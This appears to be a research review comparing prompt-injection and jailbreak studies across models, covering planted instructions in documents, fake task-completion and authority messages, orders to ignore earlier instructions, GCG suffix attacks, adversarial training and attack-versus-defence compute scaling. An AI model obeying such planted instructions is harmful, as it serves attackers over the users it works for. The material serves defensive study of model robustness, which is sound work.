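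*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced SQuAD passages with versions written by Wikipedia's editors, keeping only those that still contained the right answer, and tested 42 models in all. Sixteen BERT-type models trained on SQuAD lost at most 1.5% of their F1 overall. The small losses are unsurprising, since nobody chose the edits to mislead a model.

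Wu and colleagues also report that the errors carry over to large language models, including recent ones. They used test sets built from the smaller models' failures, so the result shows that different models share some weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a large model fails on an ordinary edited passage. The smaller models failed more often when an edit changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 72% of the cases where they kept their right answers and in 35% of the cases where at least one failed.

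### A second question inside the passage

In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) planted a second question at the end of the passage in 1,000 items from each of four datasets (SQuAD, NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). The passage contained the answers to both questions, so a model couldn't rule out the planted one as off-topic. They marked where the passage began and ended in the prompt and instructed the model to ignore any instructions inside it.

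The study reports the performance drop rate on the user's question and a second measure, the instruction discrimination rate. If $A$ is accuracy on the user's question under attack and $A'$ is accuracy on the planted question, the second measure is

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{A}{A+A'}.$$

A model that scores 60% on the user's question and 20% on the planted one has an IDR of 0.75, but a model that scores 6% and 2% has the same IDR. The drop rate is therefore also needed.

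Models that followed instructions well were not consistently easier to divert. Llama 2 70B Chat (93%), Claude 2 (91%) and Zephyr 7B (91%) scored similarly on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary user instructions. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 were among the most robust of the eight models, while Zephyr was the least robust. Alpaca 7B scored only 26% on the test and was also easy to divert. Size didn't predict robustness well either, although the models with 7 billion parameters did worst. Llama 2 70B was no more robust than some models with 13 billion parameters, and the most robust open model was Vicuna 33B.

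Li and colleagues also suggest that models with a better understanding of the prompt may be more vulnerable to stronger attacks, but their result doesn't show that this understanding is the cause. When they added a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the three most robust models lost much more accuracy than before, while the least robust barely changed. The least robust models had already lost much of their accuracy to the plain planted question, so they had less left to lose.

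The planted question hurt performance most when it came at the end of the passage, particularly for the less robust models. Putting the user's question after the passage generally helped, though not for GPT-3.5. Both results fit a tendency for models to act on whatever comes last.

Three people also read the responses to 100 items and sorted them by which question the model had tried to answer. Their ranking broadly agreed with the automatic one, but they found that Claude 2 and Zephyr often answered both questions. Claude 2 counts as robust because it kept answering the user's question, even though it often answered the attacker's too.

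### Planted instructions in SQuAD passages

In *MINE*, the planted instruction is unrelated to the user's question, for example a request for an advertisement. *MINE* measured accuracy on the user's question separately from the attack success rate, which is the share of responses that carried out the planted instruction. The table gives both as percentages, accuracy first, for 694 SQuAD questions with no defence.

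| How the instruction appears | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 30B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 45 / 79 | 58 / 58 | 70 / 37 |
| After characters that break the formatting | 35 / 84 | 53 / 59 | 72 / 43 |
| After an order to ignore earlier instructions | 16 / 91 | 24 / 76 | 35 / 77 |
| After a fake exchange that ends the task | 5 / 95 | 9 / 92 | 20 / 97 |
| After a gradual change of topic | 14 / 88 | 0 / 99 | 0 / 98 |
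| Average | 23 / 87 | 29 / 76 | 39 / 70 |

The largest model was less than half as likely as the smallest to follow a plain injected instruction, but it was more likely to follow one introduced by a gradual change of topic. The largest model looks moderately safer on average, but an attacker who could choose among the five methods would succeed at least 95% of the time against any of the three models. The models come from two families and several releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

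Many responses completed both the user's task and the attacker's. When the attack was a plain instruction, the smallest model's accuracy and attack success rate added up to 124%, so at least 24% of its responses did both. Studies that recorded only accuracy could not show this overlap. In contrast, the attack that changed the topic gradually replaced the user's task almost completely. It reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 92.5% to 0.4%.

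*CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to models' inability to distinguish data from instructions. However, the 70-billion-parameter model ignored most of the planted instructions when they were plain, which suggests that this ability is weak rather than absent. The model failed almost completely when the added text imitated the structure or flow of a conversation.

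The ranking of the two larger models also depends on the dataset. On questions from TriviaQA, the average attack success rate was 72% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 68% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 54% for Qwen3. On SQuAD, Qwen3 was more vulnerable than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

An attack can do harm even when the model doesn't follow its instruction. A filter trained to find and remove planted instructions cut the success rate of the attack that changes topic gradually to zero for Llama 3.1 70B, but the model then answered only 4% of the users' questions correctly. An attacker who only wanted to stop the model from answering would still have succeeded.

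Phan and colleagues propose a filter that keeps the sentences most relevant to the question and drops the rest, whether or not they look suspicious. With this filter, the same model's accuracy averaged 92% and attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. An adaptive attack, written with full knowledge of the filter and planted in two places, raised the success rate to 5%.

To test the effect of length, the researchers had a language model expand each passage to about 4,000 words without repeating the answer. The longer passages did little to protect models without a defence. Their average success rate hardly changed for the smallest model, fell from 76% to 73% for Qwen3 and rose from 70% to 76% for the largest. The relevance filter, however, worked less well on the longer passages, where the adaptive attack's success rate rose from 5% to 23%.

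### Judgements about long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions planted in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model has to judge or summarise the document rather than find a short answer in it. In the main setting, the attacker wants a score of 8 or 9 out of 9 for a scientific paper, a "qualified" verdict on a résumé, a particular link in an email summary, or approval of a code change.

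Three of these outcomes can happen without an attack, so the study also recorded how often each model produced them from clean documents. Each cell in the table gives the percentages with no attack, with a plain instruction and with a message from a supposed authority, each measured on 100 artificial documents.

| Model | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
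| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2 / 88 / 96 | 5 / 93 / 98 | 1 / 42 / 83 | 9 / 57 / 91 |
| DeepSeek LLM, 7B | 3 / 81 / 94 | 6 / 89 / 97 | 2 / 36 / 79 | 11 / 49 / 89 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 / 100 / 100 | 7 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 21 / 70 | 13 / 34 / 87 |
| Apertus, 8B | 3 / 77 / 92 | 7 / 85 / 95 | 2 / 32 / 76 | 12 / 45 / 87 |
| Ministral 3, 8B | 4 / 79 / 93 | 5 / 87 / 96 | 3 / 34 / 77 | 10 / 47 / 88 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 2 / 100 / 100 | 8 / 58 / 100 | 0 / 91 / 97 | 26 / 75 / 94 |
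| GPT-4o | 2 / 48 / 82 | 5 / 12 / 76 | 0 / 1 / 69 | 27 / 27 / 89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 / 59 / 79 | 5 / 18 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 68 | 27 / 30 / 86 |

The plain instruction is the simplest attack in the benchmark, a single sentence that asks for the result the attacker wants. It succeeded every time on paper reviews for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and on résumés for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of these results comes from 100 documents, so the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate is 97%.

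The same instruction had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's code reviews. Its 27% success rate equals the rate at which GPT-4o approved the clean code changes, so without this baseline the attack would have seemed to work. For the email summaries, the baseline is close to zero because a model is unlikely to produce the attacker's link by chance.

No task was the most vulnerable for every model. The plain instruction worked better on résumés than on emails for Llama 3.1 8B, but worked better on emails for Qwen3 8B. Part of the difference between models may come from how the researchers formatted the prompts. They gave the GPT models the user's task in a separate system message, but joined the task and the document into one message for Qwen3, which removed a cue that could help a model tell the task from the document.

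The authority message succeeded at least as often as the plain instruction in every cell, and it greatly narrowed the gap between the GPT models and the others. The version for paper reviews is presented as a message from the conference's organisers. It praises the paper, lists awards and then demands a high score, so it combines false evidence with an instruction. A score of 9 may result from the demand or from the praise, and the success rate doesn't show which. A defence that only removes instructions would leave the false praise in place.

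Liu and colleagues report similar trends on real documents, but the authority message succeeded on only 42% of the real résumés, compared with at least 76% of the artificial résumés for every model in the table. It succeeded on all of the real papers, emails and code changes. It also worked on newer models, succeeding 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 98% against Qwen3.5 9B when averaged over the four tasks with artificial documents, with baselines of 8% and 10%.

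As with short passages, length affected defended models more than undefended ones. When the model saw only a paper's abstract, the attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defence and never against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to resist injection. With the full paper, the reported rates were 98% without the defence and 78% with it. However, these two rates match the study's averages over all four tasks, and its separate results for paper review are 100% both with and without the defence, so the defence may have failed more than 78% of the time on full papers.

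## Planted instructions tested across pairs of tasks

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* tested whether some tasks are easier to hijack or to inject than others. Liu and colleagues used the same seven tasks as targets and as injections, and ran all 49 pairs on ten models. In five of the tasks, the model labels text by deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a message is hateful, whether one sentence follows from another, whether a review is positive, or whether a text message is spam. In the other two, it corrects a text's grammar or summarises it in at most ten words.

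For each pair of tasks, the researchers sampled 100 combinations of a target text and an injected text. When the two tasks were the same, they chose texts with different correct answers so that they could tell from the response which text the model had classified.

The paper's main results use its Combined Attack, which adds a false statement that the target task is complete, then an order to ignore earlier instructions, then the injected task. Against GPT-4, this attack had an average success value of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the injected task alone, so most of the success did not depend on the text before it.

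### Scoring an injected task

As before, $\tilde{x}$ is the compromised data. Write $s^t$ for the target instruction, and $s^e$, $x^e$ and $y^e$ for the injected instruction, its data and its right answer. The attack success value (ASV) is the model's score on the injected task under attack:

$$\mathrm{ASV} = \mathrm{mean}\left[m\left(f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x}),\; y^e\right)\right].$$

The scoring function $m$ depends on the injected task. When the task asks for a label, $m$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. When it asks for a summary or a corrected sentence, $m$ measures how much the response's wording overlaps with a reference text, so even a good response scores well below 1.

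A model will rarely do better on a task that an attacker has planted than on the same task when a user asks for it. The direct score, which the paper treats as an upper bound on the ASV, is therefore

$$\mathrm{mean}\left[m\left(f(s^e \oplus x^e),\; y^e\right)\right].$$

The matching rate (MR) replaces the right answer with the model's own response to the direct request:

$$\mathrm{MR} = \mathrm{mean}\left[m\left(f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x}),\; f(s^e \oplus x^e)\right)\right].$$

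In one pair of tasks, a user asks GPT-4 whether a text message is spam, and the message contains a planted request to summarise another text. The ASV for this pair was 0.41. GPT-4 also scored 0.41 when a user asked for the summaries directly, so the ASV does not mean that more than half of the attacks failed. The matching rate was 0.83. When the planted request was to classify a review instead, both the ASV and the direct score were 0.94. Planted requests scored as high as direct ones in both cases, even though one ASV was more than twice the other.

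The ceiling is approximate because, with 100 combinations per pair, chance alone can raise an ASV a few points above the direct score, as happened in several of GPT-4's results.

### The injected task mattered more than the target task

The table gives averages over the ten models. The direct scores are averages of the published scores for each model.

| Task | ASV as target task | ASV as injected task | Direct score | MR as injected task |
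|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Grammar correction | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Hate detection | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Inference | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Spam detection | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Summarisation | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The attack success value (ASV) depended much more on the injected task than on the target task. It was 0.34 when the injected task was summarisation and 0.89 when it was sentiment analysis, but stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 across target tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment analysis is easier to inject because it is less challenging.

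The direct scores support a version of this explanation. For six of the seven injected tasks, the ASV was at least 93% of the direct score, so models did the planted task about as well as when they were asked to do it directly. The low figures for summarisation and grammar correction mostly reflect how those tasks are scored.

Matching rates support the same conclusion. On this measure, the gap between sentiment analysis and summarisation shrinks from 55 points to 23, and grammar correction moves from second-lowest to the middle. Scoring probably also accounts for part of the remaining gap, because two faithful summaries of the same text can use different words.

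Spam detection is the exception, with an ASV at 83% of the direct score. One reason is that when both tasks were spam detection and the attacker wanted the answer "not spam", the attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4 but at most 22% against each of the four Llama 2 and Vicuna models.

The matching rate can be misleading. On the same pair, Llama 2 7B had a matching rate of 0.66 but an ASV of 0.00. A model that calls most messages spam would produce this result, since it would often give the same wrong answer with and without the attack.

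### Conditions in which the target task did matter

All seven target tasks used short texts, and every prompt put the user's instruction first and the attacker's text last. The target task mattered more under other conditions.

As a defence, Liu and colleagues added a warning to GPT-4's instruction that malicious users might try to change it. Without the warning, the attack success value (ASV) was about 0.75 for every target task. With it, the ASV fell to 0.13 for hate detection and 0.17 for duplicate sentence detection, but only to 0.73 for summarisation. When they repeated the user's instruction after the data, the ASV fell to 0.26 for sentiment analysis, compared with 0.70 for summarisation. A summary can legitimately contain almost anything in the text, which may make it harder for a model to recognise that a planted request is out of place.

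The target task also affects how easily a program can detect an attack. If the user asked for a label, the program can check whether the response is one of the allowed labels. This check missed 15% to 17% of attacks on the five labelling tasks, and in nearly all of those the injected task used the same labels as the target task. It missed every attack on summarisation and grammar correction, since any text could be a valid answer. Adding worked examples of the target task to the prompt had little effect on the ASV, although it roughly halved the losses in *PromptRobust*.

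Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between target tasks, even without a defence, using BIPIA, a benchmark first released in 2023. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, they tested 25 models in five applications. They placed malicious instructions at the beginning, middle or end of a document and measured the share of prompts on which the model carried them out.

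| Application | Average of 25 models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | 7% | 15% |
| Questions about web pages | 6% | 28% |
| Questions about tables | 8% | 35% |
| Summaries of articles | 20% | 39% |
| Questions about code | 24% | 29% |

The success rate for code isn't comparable with the others because it comes from a separate set of attacks, which try to insert harmful code. Among the other four applications, summarisation was the most vulnerable. Yi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's layout may be responsible. In the three question-answering applications, the user's question came after the document, but in summarisation nothing followed the document. Attacks also worked best when placed at the end of a document, as Li and colleagues' planted questions did.

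If this explanation is right, it could also account for the nearly equal ASVs in the 49-pair experiment, where nothing followed the attacker's text. But layout probably isn't the whole cause, because GPT-4 was almost as vulnerable on tables as on summaries, and in the 49-pair experiment a repeated instruction did little to protect its summaries.

Newer evidence also suggests that summarisation is more vulnerable than question answering, at least for long documents. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in 13 datasets and tested them on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. With a plain instruction and no defence, attacks succeeded 80% and 85% of the time on two long-document summarisation datasets, but only 10% and 14% of the time on two long-document question-answering datasets. On short passages the rates were close, at 92% for summaries and 86% for SQuAD questions.

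These differences almost disappeared under an adaptive attack, in which another model rewrote the planted instruction in ten styles and then revised it based on the target's responses. This attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on every dataset, although it had many attempts at each item. The target task therefore seems to matter most when an attack is weak or a defence is in place.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found in industrial documents, as in the 49 pairs, that success depended more on what the attacker asked for than on the target task. Average success ranged only from 59.0% to 70.4% across target tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection. Instructions to falsify information succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the target task. Success for instructions to suppress information varied more with the target task, from 27% in predictive maintenance to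 78% in quality inspection.

### Model size and the ability to do the injected task

Liu and colleagues found that the Combined Attack was generally more effective on larger models, with a correlation of 0.63 between ASV and model size. The table lists the models by the sizes given in the paper. The direct scores and ASVs are averages of the paper's published results, and the last column shows their ratio, calculated before rounding.

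| Model | Parameters | Direct score | ASV | ASV as share of direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.5 trillion | 0.76 | 0.75 | 98% |
| PaLM 2 | 340 billion | 0.75 | 0.71 | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 154 billion | 0.69 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Bard | 137 billion | 0.74 | 0.69 | 93% |
| Vicuna 33B | 33 billion | 0.61 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | 0.75 | 0.69 | 92% |
| Vicuna 13B | 13 billion | 0.55 | 0.51 | 94% |
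| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 0.59 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 0.54 | 0.52 | 95% |
| InternLM 7B | 7 billion | 0.67 | 0.60 | 90% |

With only ten models, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.9. The sizes of the four largest models are also uncertain, because their developers had not disclosed them. The paper says in its introduction that Bard runs on PaLM 2, but its table lists quite different sizes for the two, perhaps because the versions differed.

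Measuring size on a log scale raises the correlation to about 0.77, but the trend comes from the gap between four commercial models, with an average ASV of 0.69, and six open ones, with an average of 0.56. Among the open models alone, the correlation with size is close to zero. The commercial models differed from the open ones in training as well as size, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap. The paper points out that Vicuna 33B had a higher ASV than Vicuna 13B, but the difference is only one point.

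Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including planted ones. This combines two things that can vary separately. Let $w$ be the share of planted instructions that a model follows, which might loosely be called its willingness, and let $a$ be its score on the injected task when it does follow them, or its ability. If a response that ignores the attack scores zero on the injected task, then

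$$\mathrm{ASV} = w \times a.$$

A model that follows 70% of planted instructions and answers 95% of those correctly has an ASV of 0.67, while one that follows 90% and answers 60% of those correctly has an ASV of 0.54. The first model looks more vulnerable by ASV, although it resists attacks more often.

If we use the direct score as an estimate of $a$, the last column of the table estimates $w$. It is 98% for GPT-4 and 95% for Llama 2 7B, so these two models seem to have followed planted instructions almost equally often. Most of the 23-point gap between their ASVs would then come from GPT-4 being better at the tasks. Across all ten models, ASV has a correlation of about 0.96 with direct score, much higher than its correlation with model size.

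This estimate of $w$ is rough, particularly for weak models. Llama 2 7B had a direct score of 0.50 on the two-label inference task, no better than guessing, and its ASV on that task was also about 0.50. It may have followed the attacker's instruction only far enough to pick one of the attacker's labels.

The experiment doesn't settle whether larger models followed more planted instructions. Matching rates should depend less on ability, but they still correlated with model size at 0.64, which seems to support the paper's explanation. However, a low matching rate can come from inconsistent answers as well as from resistance. A model that guesses at random between two labels will match its own earlier answer only half the time, even if it follows every planted instruction.

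Yi and colleagues found a similar trend when they measured capability instead of size. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' responses. The correlation between these ratings and attack success was 0.66 on the four text applications but -0.03 on code.

They offer two explanations for the missing trend on code. The ratings measure general ability and may not reflect coding ability. GPT-4 also recognised that some of the code was harmful and refused to produce it, especially when it would have changed the user's files or system, so greater ability reduced $w$ in those cases. The trend on text also had clear exceptions. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest rating of the 25 models, but attacks on it succeeded only 8% of the time overall, compared with 31% for GPT-4.

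### Models trained to rank instructions by source

Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier. In the 49-pair experiment, GPT-4 received the user's instruction in a system message and the data in a separate user message, but still had the highest ASV. Separate messages evidently did not protect a model whose responses depended little on the distinction. Developers have since trained models to prioritize system instructions over instructions in data, a method OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy.

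*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reran the 49 pairs on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained in this way. The model scored 0.71 without an attack and its ASV was 0.68, so $w$ was about 96%, within the range of the older models. The paper describes its prompts as instruction and data joined end to end. If the researchers sent them in that form, nothing marked which text should have priority, and the test would understate what the training can do.

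Jia and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. One method, StruQ, trains the model on examples of attacks paired with the desired responses. The other, SecAlign, trains it to prefer a response that follows the user over one that follows the attacker.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Score without attack | ASV, Combined Attack | ASV, GCG |
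|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| With SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Both methods made the model worse at its ordinary tasks, which would lower the ASV even if the model followed just as many planted instructions. But the loss of ability is far too small to explain an ASV of 0.03 or 0.06, so the training must have greatly reduced $w$. Much of this protection disappeared when GCG searched for text to place before the planted instruction. A version of GCG adapted to the defences raised the ASV to 1.00 for StruQ and 0.46 for SecAlign. The GCG results come from only 50 combinations, because the search takes a lot of computation.

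*PIArena* estimates $w$ more directly for newer models, because its injected tasks require almost no ability. The attacker wants the response to include a phishing link, an advertisement, a false notice that the user's access has run out, or a fake system error. The table shows results for a plain instruction planted in SQuAD passages. A judge model scored both the answers to the users' questions and the attacks.

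| Model | Users' questions answered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 56% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 59% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 66% | 86% |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 31% |

Planted instructions succeeded at nearly the same rate against the three smallest models of known size, although the largest of the three has more than 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant model and also the best at answering users' questions under attack, which suggests that following instructions well doesn't necessarily make a model easier to hijack. All of these models can presumably print a link or an error message, so the differences in attack success mostly reflect how each developer trained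 its model to treat instructions in data.

Marking text by its source doesn't stop every attack, even on models trained to use the marks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed malicious emails from a public contest on models released afterwards, giving them to GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini as tool output. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, even though nobody had tuned them to either model. They also succeeded 32% of the time on the injection-resistant Meta SecAlign, compared with less than 5% for attacks on that model in two earlier benchmarks.

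General capability also does not reliably predict vulnerability among recent models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that attacks in a public contest against AI agents succeeded in 8.5% of chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% with Kimi K2, although both models scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science.

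## Controlled experiments on model size

Comparisons between products mix the effect of model size with that of training. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that larger open models wrote insecure code more often when requests were vague, but cautioned that size may not be the cause. Size may not explain the 0.63 correlation in the 49-pair experiment either.

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested attacks on seven open models, ranging from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, that assessed notices to pilots. The attacks succeeded between 52.9% and 63.9% of the time, with no trend by model size. Success rates were also nearly the same for small and large models from the same developer. They were 63.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 57.1% and 56.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The study used only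 about 140 prompts per model, so it could have missed a difference of several points.

Comparing models within a single family gives a cleaner test of size, particularly in Pythia, whose models were all pre-trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 offers a less controlled comparison because its models may have been trained on different amounts of data. Alibaba has not published the amount for each size, but Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion.

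### Suffix attacks on Pythia and Qwen2.5

Howe and colleagues turned base models into classifiers by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label. This removed some parameters, so their Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They fine-tuned every model in the same way on 20,000 examples of each task. The table gives clean accuracy for the smallest and largest model in each family, from the worst of the repeated training runs.

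| Task | Question | Pythia | Qwen2.5 | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98%, 99% | 99.5%, 99.5% | 10 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86%, 96% | 95%, 97% | 10 |
| Helpful | Which of two assistants is more helpful? | 61%, 61% | 67%, 71% | 2 |
| Harmless | Which of two assistants is less harmful? | 59%, 69% | 67%, 71% | 2 |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5%, 99.5% | not tested | 10 |
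| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 88%, 96% | not tested | 2 |

The experiments used three attacks, each of which adds a short string of tokens to the end of the prompt. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or it runs out of attempts. GCG uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens. BEAST builds the string one token at a time and keeps the best few candidates at each step. Every attack was run separately against each model and each item, so none of the results come from transfer attacks.

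The results under GCG depended on the task:

- **IMDB:** the success rate fell from nearly 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest.
- **Spam:** the success rate was higher against the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model than against one with 124 million, which is more than 50 times smaller.
- **WordLength:** size made no difference.

Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and not clearly on Helpful. Higher accuracy doesn't explain why robustness improved on some tasks and not others, since larger Pythia models were more accurate on both IMDB and WordLength but more robust only on IMDB.

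The success rates are not comparable across tasks, because GCG ran for ten steps on some tasks and two on others. The Helpful results are also hard to interpret, because changing an answer that was a lucky guess says little about robustness. If a model with 61% accuracy knows some answers and guesses the rest, it knows only 22% of them, and about two-thirds of its right answers are lucky guesses.

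Word-level edits gave similarly mixed results in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025). After one attack on MMLU questions, smaller models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family. However, the small Llama models had already scored about as well as the large ones before the attack, so the questions barely separated the models by ability.

On harmful requests from StrongREJECT, larger Qwen2.5 Instruct models were steadily more robust to GCG. Unlike the classifiers, these models had safety training. The count excluded requests that a model had answered before the attack, so the smallest model was scored only on those it refused most readily. This probably made it look more robust than it was, so the larger models' true advantage may be greater.

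### How success grows with the attacker's compute

The attacker's compute had a more regular effect than model size. Let $\rho$ be the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues fitted

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

When $\rho$ is small, this is close to $\rho = 10^b\kappa^a$. With $a = 0.5$, for example, an attacker who uses four times as much compute doubles the success rate.

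A fair comparison has to account for larger models taking more compute to attack, because each attack step involves running the model. For a model with $N$ parameters, processing $T$ tokens takes about $2NT$ operations, and pre-training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$. The ratio of attack compute to pre-training compute therefore doesn't depend on $N$. Since $D$ is the same for every Pythia model, the same number of attack steps uses the same fraction of pre-training compute at every model size.

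Measured this way, larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less. But size made almost no difference to $a$ for GCG on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and larger models in both families had a higher $a$ for BEAST on Spam. Reaching a given success rate also took more attack steps on larger Pythia models, but about the same number on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

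### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked examples paired with the correct answers. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. They made the attack stronger as training went on because a fixed attack soon stopped finding errors.

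On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Accuracy on clean items stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required more. Models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so a large model that started out more robust stayed ahead by about the same margin.

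Training against GCG also protected models from some new attacks. Models of every size that trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker moved the adversarial string from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, training did not reliably protect any model, although the researchers ran that test only once per model.

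Training against random strings helped small models more than larger ones. For small models, it reduced the success rate of GCG from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models had been failing for simpler reasons, which this training could fix.

### Whether attack or defence gains more from extra compute

As the defender spends more on adversarial training, the attacker has to spend more to keep succeeding. Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute it took to maintain a 2% success rate after different amounts of training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results roughly follow a straight line with slope $s$, so the required attack compute $\kappa$ depends on the defence compute $D$ as

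$$\kappa \propto D^{s}.$$

If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $\kappa$ by $2^s$, where $s$ is the slope. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up by increasing $\kappa$ by a factor of less than 2.

If the slope is 0.5, doubling the defender's compute raises the compute the attacker needs by only 41%, and the defender must quadruple its compute to double the attacker's requirement. If both sides double their compute ten times (a 1,024-fold increase), the attacker needs only 32 times as much as before to maintain a 2% success rate, and the remaining 32-fold surplus will raise that rate. Slopes were even lower when the model faced an attack it hadn't trained on.

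A slope below 1 describes how attack and defense compute grow relative to each other, not which side uses more. The defender trains the model once, but the attacker's figure covers only a single input, so an attacker with many targets has to spend that compute many times.

Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, because the attacker needed more compute relative to what the defender had used. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates far beyond the classifiers they tested, which had at most 11.6 billion parameters. It also assumes that both sides keep using the same methods, but defenders can generate training examples with less compute than GCG requires, add filters, or have the model reason for longer before each answer.

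### The kind of attack and the stage of training

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger chat models also resist simpler jailbreaks. They attacked models with 200 HarmBench requests, allowing ten steps for each. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, and JailBroken, which randomly picks one of eight ready-made ways to disguise it. The table gives success rates as percentages.

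| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5B | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 73 | 97 | 94 |
| Tulu 3, 8B, after instruction tuning | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Tulu 3, 8B, after preference training | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Tulu 3, 8B, after final reinforcement learning | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3, 4B, with extra safety training | 67 | 75 | 83 |

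Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted GCG better, as they did on StrongREJECT, but size gave little protection against the other two attacks. An attacker who can choose the method would therefore succeed almost as often against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the smallest one.

Differences in training between models of the same size mattered much more than size did. For Tulu 3, an openly documented family, the success rate of the JailBroken attack rose from 50% to 90% between instruction tuning and the end of training. The Qwen2.5 rates differed by only five percentage points across a 15-fold range of sizes. Extra safety training of Qwen3 reduced the success rate of PAIR but nearly doubled that of GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the extra training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings GCG finds.

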